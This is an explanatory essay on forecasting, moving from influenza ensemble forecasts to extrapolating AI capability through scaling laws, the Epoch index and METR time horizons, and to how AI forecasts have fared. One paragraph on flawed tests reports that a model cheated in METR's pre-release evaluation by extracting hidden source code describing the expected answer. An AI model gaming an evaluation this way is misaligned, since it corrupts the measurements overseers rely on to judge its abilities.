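Weighting models by past performance has had mixed results. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) combined 21 models for the severe 2017–18 flu season, using weights fixed beforehand from seven earlier seasons. The combination beat all 21 models, and it beat CDC's unweighted average by 0.337 to 0.321 (higher is better).

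In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tried weighting the models in an ensemble based on the previous two, four or six weeks. No version consistently beat the unweighted median. One reduced the error of national forecasts by 3% and 9% in two seasons, then increased it by 8% in the third.

#### Cases, deaths and turning points

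COVID-19 case forecasts were much less reliable than death forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline at state level, and 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, most states' case counts fell outside the 95% range at every horizon.

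This contrast supports observability as an explanation. Deaths follow reported cases by some weeks, so reported cases give forecasters part of the information they need to predict deaths, while they have no equally clear signal for predicting cases. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found the same split, with an ensemble that forecast deaths well but could not beat the baseline for cases three and four weeks ahead. The comparison is imperfect because deaths and cases also differ in other ways. Extra signals, such as internet searches and surveys, have improved case forecasts only modestly.

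Influenza forecasts also failed at turning points. As hospital admissions surged in November 2022, the ensemble's 95% range for the following week contained the outcome in as few as 29% of places. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the lowest figure was 15%.

Pooling can make this failure worse. Suppose three models each predict a peak of 1,000 admissions in a different week and 400 in all other weeks. In each of those three weeks, two models predict 400 and one predicts 1,000, so the ensemble median is 400 throughout and shows no peak, even though all three models predicted one.

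Overconfidence also contributed, as Silver's argument would suggest. Lopez and colleagues found that the COVID-19 baseline, which always predicted no change, still beat most teams during rapid rises and falls because its ranges were wider.

Epidemics are reflexive, meaning that a forecast can change their course. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* contrasts them with weather, where people's responses to a forecast have no measurable effect on the outcome. *Why does forecasting fail?* gives the example of a government that imposes a lockdown because of a forecast shortage of intensive care beds, and so prevents the shortage.

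But most teams forecast too few cases as waves grew, whereas they would have forecast too many if warnings had mainly defeated themselves. Changes in behaviour probably caused more error because the models left them out than because people were reacting to the forecasts. Only 3 of the 26 case models assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period, and Rosenfeld and Tibshirani (2021), in *Epidemic tracking and forecasting*, point out that public data rarely measure things like compliance with official advice.

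#### No clear trend in influenza

Influenza forecasts have not yet shown steady progress in more than a decade of scoring. Calculated from the scores that Frutos and colleagues report, the ensemble's skill relative to the baseline in national forecasts was 30% in 2022–23, 26% in 2023–24 and 44% in 2024–25. The 2024–25 figure may reflect an unusual season with several peaks, in which a baseline that assumes no change scores poorly. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* also finds that some seasons are more predictable than others, and that the ensemble beats the baseline by more in the more predictable ones.

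In 2021 the hub changed its target from doctor visits for influenza-like illness to hospital admissions with confirmed influenza. The new target is more useful to hospitals, but the change means there is no continuous record for measuring progress since 2013.

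## How AI capability is forecast from trends

Forecasters of AI capability have to change their target every year or two, because models keep reaching the top of the tests that measure them. Influenza forecasters lost a continuous record after one such change. AI forecasters usually extrapolate by plotting a measure of capability against time or computing power and extending the line. They mostly use a model's prediction error (scaling laws), its position on a scale that merges many tests (the Epoch Capabilities Index), or the length of the tasks it can complete (METR's time horizon).

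### Scaling laws

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it 20% has a loss of 1.6. When researchers train similar models with different amounts of computing power, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

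loss = floor + constant × compute^(−exponent)

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The floor is the loss due to the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. Suppose the floor is 1.7, the exponent is 0.15 and today's model has a loss of 2.2, so 0.5 is reducible. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible part to 0.35, and a hundred times cuts it to 0.25. Each further halving needs another hundredfold increase in compute.

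The curve predicts loss very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting it to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The resulting forecast of GPT-4's final loss, made shortly after training began, was accurate.

Forecasting abilities from loss is much harder, partly because many tasks require many correct steps in a row. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds on 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds on 36%, and at 99% on 82%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole task.

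Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lower it by learning football scores or by learning to write proofs. Developers now train models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks and can add abilities without lowering the loss on ordinary text. The GPT-4 report extrapolated success on some programming problems, but it also describes a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

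### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, measure abilities directly. But few of them can compare models released years apart, because old models fail new benchmarks and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. To make such comparisons, the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one index using item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams.

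*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In essence, the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. If D is 150 and s is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50% and one at 160 should score 73%.

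Models that took several tests make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model A scores 27% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50%, which puts B 10 points above A on the capability scale. On a harder benchmark with the same s, B scores 50% and model C scores 73%. C is then 10 points above B and 20 points above A, although A and C never took the same test.

Epoch AI first adjusts the raw scores for guessing and for known faults. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75, or 60%. The first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, had an error rate of 43%. If that made 57% the best possible score, a raw score of 40% becomes 40 / 57, or about 70%.

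Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and a version of GPT-5 150. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score was above the trend, and the five-point increase equals about four months of progress at the trend rate.

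A jump of this size is only moderately larger than the changes in existing models' scores. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, and by November GPT-6 Astra stood at 169. The scores probably changed because Epoch AI re-estimates them as new results come in. Each revision equals roughly two months of progress.

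A single number also hides differences between subjects. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics alone, a record at the time, but it scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) refitted the data and found four separate kinds of ability, including scientific knowledge and acting as an agent. A forecaster who extends the overall line assumes that the mix of abilities behind it will stay useful for their purpose.

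Index points are also not equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them with IQ points, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. A straight line on the index therefore shows steady progress only in the units its formula defines.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to understand: the time a person needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task, typically six times, and METR fits this curve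 to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that p falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p = 0.5. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours and β is 0.7. On the curve, its chance of success is 33% on a four-hour task, 67% on a one-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% time horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would take to do the task. Under that model, the 80% time horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, or 39 minutes, and the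 99% time horizon would be under two minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than someone who already knows it.

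#### Growth since 2019

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks. This change alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*.

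METR published a further update in November 2026 that included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* a time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

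| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The choice between these rates affects a forecast more than almost anything else. In two years, 40 hours would grow to about 11 working weeks at the original pace, or about two working years at the newest pace.

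#### Robustness of the estimates

The doubling time is more robust than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3, but it would not change the doubling time, because every time horizon would change by the same factor. At the most recent pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches a given time horizon by only about four months.

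The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it did. Measured times are also scarcest for long tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured times.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But part of the early growth came from crossing a range where longer tasks were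 hardly any harder, so early growth is a poor guide to growth once tasks last weeks.

### How uncertain an extrapolation should be

In a random walk with drift, a measure changes each year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ and a permanent effect. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond applied this model to the logarithm of technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). The model gives a simple rule for how wide a forecast's range should be.

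The error of a forecast T years ahead has two parts. T new shocks will accumulate, with a combined variance of Tσ². The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m years of data, so the estimate has a variance of σ²/m. That error repeats every year, which multiplies it by T and its variance by T². Adding the parts gives

error variance = σ² × (T + T²/m)

The table shows the standard error, the square root of this variance, in multiples of σ:

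| Years of record | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The index's trend of 14 points a year is based on about two years of data. If σ were 3 points, the forecast rise would be 14 ± 3.7 points after one year and 70 ± 12.5 after five, and a 95% range would be about twice as wide. When the forecast period is longer than the data record, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the underlying rate.

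Measuring AI capability more often barely improves the estimate of its drift, or average rate of change. In a random walk, the best estimate of the drift is the total change divided by the number of years, so only the first and last measurements matter. Testing a new model every week would show how large the shocks are, but the drift estimate from a two-year record would remain about as uncertain.

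METR's trend is a straight line only when the time horizon is counted in doublings, so forecast errors multiply or divide the horizon. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (3.3 times a year) and σ is half a doubling. One standard error at five years would then be 2.1 doublings, which means multiplying or dividing the forecast by more than four. The central forecast would be a time horizon of about 2,000 working years, and nobody can time a person on a task that long.

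The formula assumes that the drift and the typical size of the shocks never change. Its ranges are therefore too narrow whenever the process that produces the trend or the instrument that measures it might change.

### What breaks a trend

#### Saturated and flawed tests

A test stops measuring progress once models get nearly everything right, because a better model could not score noticeably higher. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

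The margin of error grows as a benchmark score nears its ceiling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That 12-fold range equals well over a year of progress at the pace METR had measured. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using, so it needed longer ones. Combining benchmarks, as the Epoch index does, postpones the problem only as long as people keep writing harder tests.

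Other benchmarks fail because their grading is faulty or their problems appeared in training data. SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix bugs in real software, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said it was no longer useful (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so nobody can say in general whether a score is too high or too low.

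The tests were also lenient. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. In October 2026, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks besides SWE-bench Verified. It judged one sound and three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

Models can also cheat during a test. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating attempts, so METR could no longer get a clear measurement from the unchanged tasks.

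#### New training methods

The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and at a rate of tenfold a year in early 2026. It forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending.

Suppose a company's total compute triples every year, and in one year it raises reinforcement learning's share from 1% to 30%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 90-fold. The next year it can grow at most tenfold, even if the company devotes all its compute to it, and after that only as fast as the total. A forecaster who extrapolated from the 90-fold year would be projecting a gain that can't recur. But in METR's November figures the pace is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not yet appeared.

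#### Slower growth in compute

A trend in AI capability over time depends on how much each increase in compute improves capability and how fast compute grows. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

With the exponent of 0.15 from the earlier example, a sixfold increase in training compute removes 24% of the reducible loss, and a 2.5-fold increase removes 13%. Chip sales are only a rough guide to the compute in any one training run, and better methods also reduce the loss. Both the index and METR's time horizon kept rising fast while growth in chip sales slowed, so either other sources of progress offset the slowdown or it has not affected these measures yet.

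#### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could also accelerate because AI does more of the research. In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and they moved their own forecasts of automated AI research earlier as a result.

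If progress in the best models everywhere sped up by the same factor, the index would rise by 28 points a year instead of 14, with a range of 18 to 42. The estimate covers one company and about a year, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change in the rate. But a straight-line forecast would miss this kind of break, because each year's gain would make the next year's gain larger.

### The gap between benchmarks and real work

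A trend in test results can continue and still mislead forecasters if the tests don't measure what they care about. Epoch AI examined this by giving models some of its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standard it expects of employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a first round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra leading at an average of 65%. In November, Hong tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

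A model's index score leaves out much of what determines its performance in this office. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks, and test designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI models instead of people. Office work also requires a model to find out for itself what matters.

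The ranking may not hold elsewhere, partly because a few tasks can change an average a lot. If the gap between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5. A 17-point gap would then be larger than chance alone usually produces, but the true gap could easily be 5 or 30 points. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering, which suggests that ability at "real work" is not a single quantity either.

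METR found a similar gap when it added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks give reinforcement learning less training signal because no program can check the answers. Even so, within a year the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. METR still expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

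In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% time horizons inferred from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside their companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because converting index points into hours adds its own error.

The effect of such a gap on a forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so performance on real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months at the newest pace but improve at the same rate. If the factor keeps growing, the benchmark's slope also overstates how fast performance on real work improves, and the delay lengthens every year. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the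 extrapolations. Four months is too short to settle the point. By the formula above, a rate estimated from four months of data has a standard error of 1.7σ a year, compared with 0.7σ for two years of data.

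## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

People were forecasting AI progress long before there were benchmarks to extrapolate. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Early forecasters like Simon overestimated how quickly AI would progress. Since 2022, forecasters have answered questions precise enough to score, and they have mostly underestimated AI capability.

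### Early predictions and surveys

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and earlier ones that had already failed. If people predict "about 20 years" in 1970 and again in 2010, their predictions are little help in working out when AI will arrive.

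Surveys of AI researchers give a more systematic record. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

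The wording of the question mattered even more. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 69 years later, in 2116. Machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation, so the gap suggests that many respondents did not work out their answers carefully.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so forecasters need questions with nearer dates to learn from their errors. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear outcomes.

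### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

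| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

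The four outcomes were not independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would miss all four. The misses are therefore closer to one large error than to four separate ones. With independent outcomes and calibrated forecasts, all four would happen together about once in 32,000 times by the superforecasters' probabilities and about once in 500 by the domain experts'. Because the outcomes are related, the experts' better result on AI could simply mean that they correctly expected more of AI in general.

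Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who does better than 84% of the others. The median still did not beat the trend rule, and the evidence that it beat predicting no change was weak.

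The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI scores were changing fast, so "no change" would have been a poor forecast for them.

The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram that year, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50.

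### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters did better in a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The table shows the five benchmark questions and draws on an analysis Epoch AI wrote with the survey's organisers. Where there are two starting scores, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
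|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change from the later starting scores would have missed by 30, so the forecasters had a skill of 67% against that baseline. The baseline is weak because scores were rising quickly, and a trend line would have been harder to beat.

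Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench. The few dozen explanations they gave suggest that some had not extrapolated the existing trend, and that others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters predicted scores that were too high, partly because scores often climb quickly towards the ceiling once a benchmark is half solved.

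The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. Some forecasters also predicted scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum.

#### Revenue

Forecasters did much worse at predicting revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

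The revenue forecast's error looks smaller when we measure it in time. If revenue grew at a steady rate during 2025, it passed the forecast of $16 billion about five months before the end of the year. If Cybench scores rose steadily, they also passed the forecast of 62% about five months early. Although the revenue forecast was too low by almost half, it was off by about as many months as the worst benchmark forecast.

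Some errors were overestimates. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

#### Who took part, and what one good year proves

AI Digest found its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They were no more accurate than those who expected it later, even though a year of rapid progress should favor people who already expected rapid progress.

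This survey doesn't show that forecasting of AI has improved since the 2022 tournament. Its forecasters were predicting one year ahead, while the tournament's participants were predicting up to three, and errors in a trend grow with the horizon. The people and the questions were also different. Scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, so they provide much less evidence than five independent successes would.

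A forecaster's success may not last either. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421, and in 2026 she published a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

A second year of results would help. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* launched a survey with AI Digest on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, but the results are still to come because most of the questions concern the end of 2026.

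### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most surveys of AI experts question them once, pay them the same whether they are right or wrong, and ask questions too vague to score. The Forecasting Research Institute designed a panel to avoid these problems, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Since June 2025 the institute has surveyed largely the same people every month, and plans to continue for at least three years.

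The first three surveys drew on 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Participants see the resolution rules and past data before they forecast. The institute ties part of their pay to accuracy, using scores that, like the Brier score, reward honest probabilities. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

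Only a small share of the experts on the institute's lists took part, so Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the make-up of those lists, which did not change the main results. They also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

#### Two forecasts that events overtook quickly

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

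But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that this section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve just five. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of 12 points. Because the question is about the best score by any model, one lucky result is enough to settle it.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than 80% of the rise that experts had predicted for the rest of the year happened in under three weeks.

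The experts' median forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, as in METR's original estimate. At the 131-day pace that METR had reported in January 2026, a time horizon of 1.5 hours in April would have grown to 5.8 hours by the end of December. The data for a better forecast were public, but the median expert either did not use them or expected a slowdown.

GPT-6 Astra has since reached a reported 50% time horizon of about a working week on METR's newer tasks. Even if its 80% time horizon is only a tenth as long, or about four hours, it is above all three medians.

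The panel's views have changed slowly. The institute twice asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Millennium Prize problems and the Riemann hypothesis

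In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by August 2025, when the panel began forecasting whether AI would solve another or substantially help solve one. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030.

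Solutions to two Millennium Prize problems were announced within 15 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs.

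#### Why the forecasts were low

One solution in 25 years gives a simple baseline. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within t years is

1 − e^(−t/25)

The end of 2027 was about 2.3 years away, which gives 9%, and the end of 2030 was 5.3 years away, which gives 19%. The experts' medians were almost identical, at 10% and 20%. The experts may have reached these figures in a different way, but their forecasts up to 2030 were about what someone who ignored AI altogether would have said.

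Forecasters with low estimates often cited this historical rate, or argued that the problems required a kind of creativity that language models lacked. Those with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run the panel, called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% by 2030.

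Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved were years too late until just before the proof. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 days before the proof. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz also points out that many people on Metaculus don't update old forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

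Machines did no better. When someone asked Claude about the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%.

#### A forecast can be wrong about the event and still score well

The panel's question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports a solution. Five mathematicians must then judge how much AI contributed. Mayland noticed that the institute's prize rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years, and so gave only a 2% chance for 2027. On that reading, a proof announced in November 2026 would come too late for the 2027 deadline but could count for 2030.

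The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defends the institute's unhurried evaluation. The median expert's 10% forecast will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01 if the 2027 question resolves "no", but 0.81 if the institute's statements are enough for a "yes". The outcome depends entirely on how the organisers read their own rule, since the mathematics is the same either way. Anyone using the panel's scores to judge how well experts understand AI should treat this question separately.

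### The size and direction of the errors

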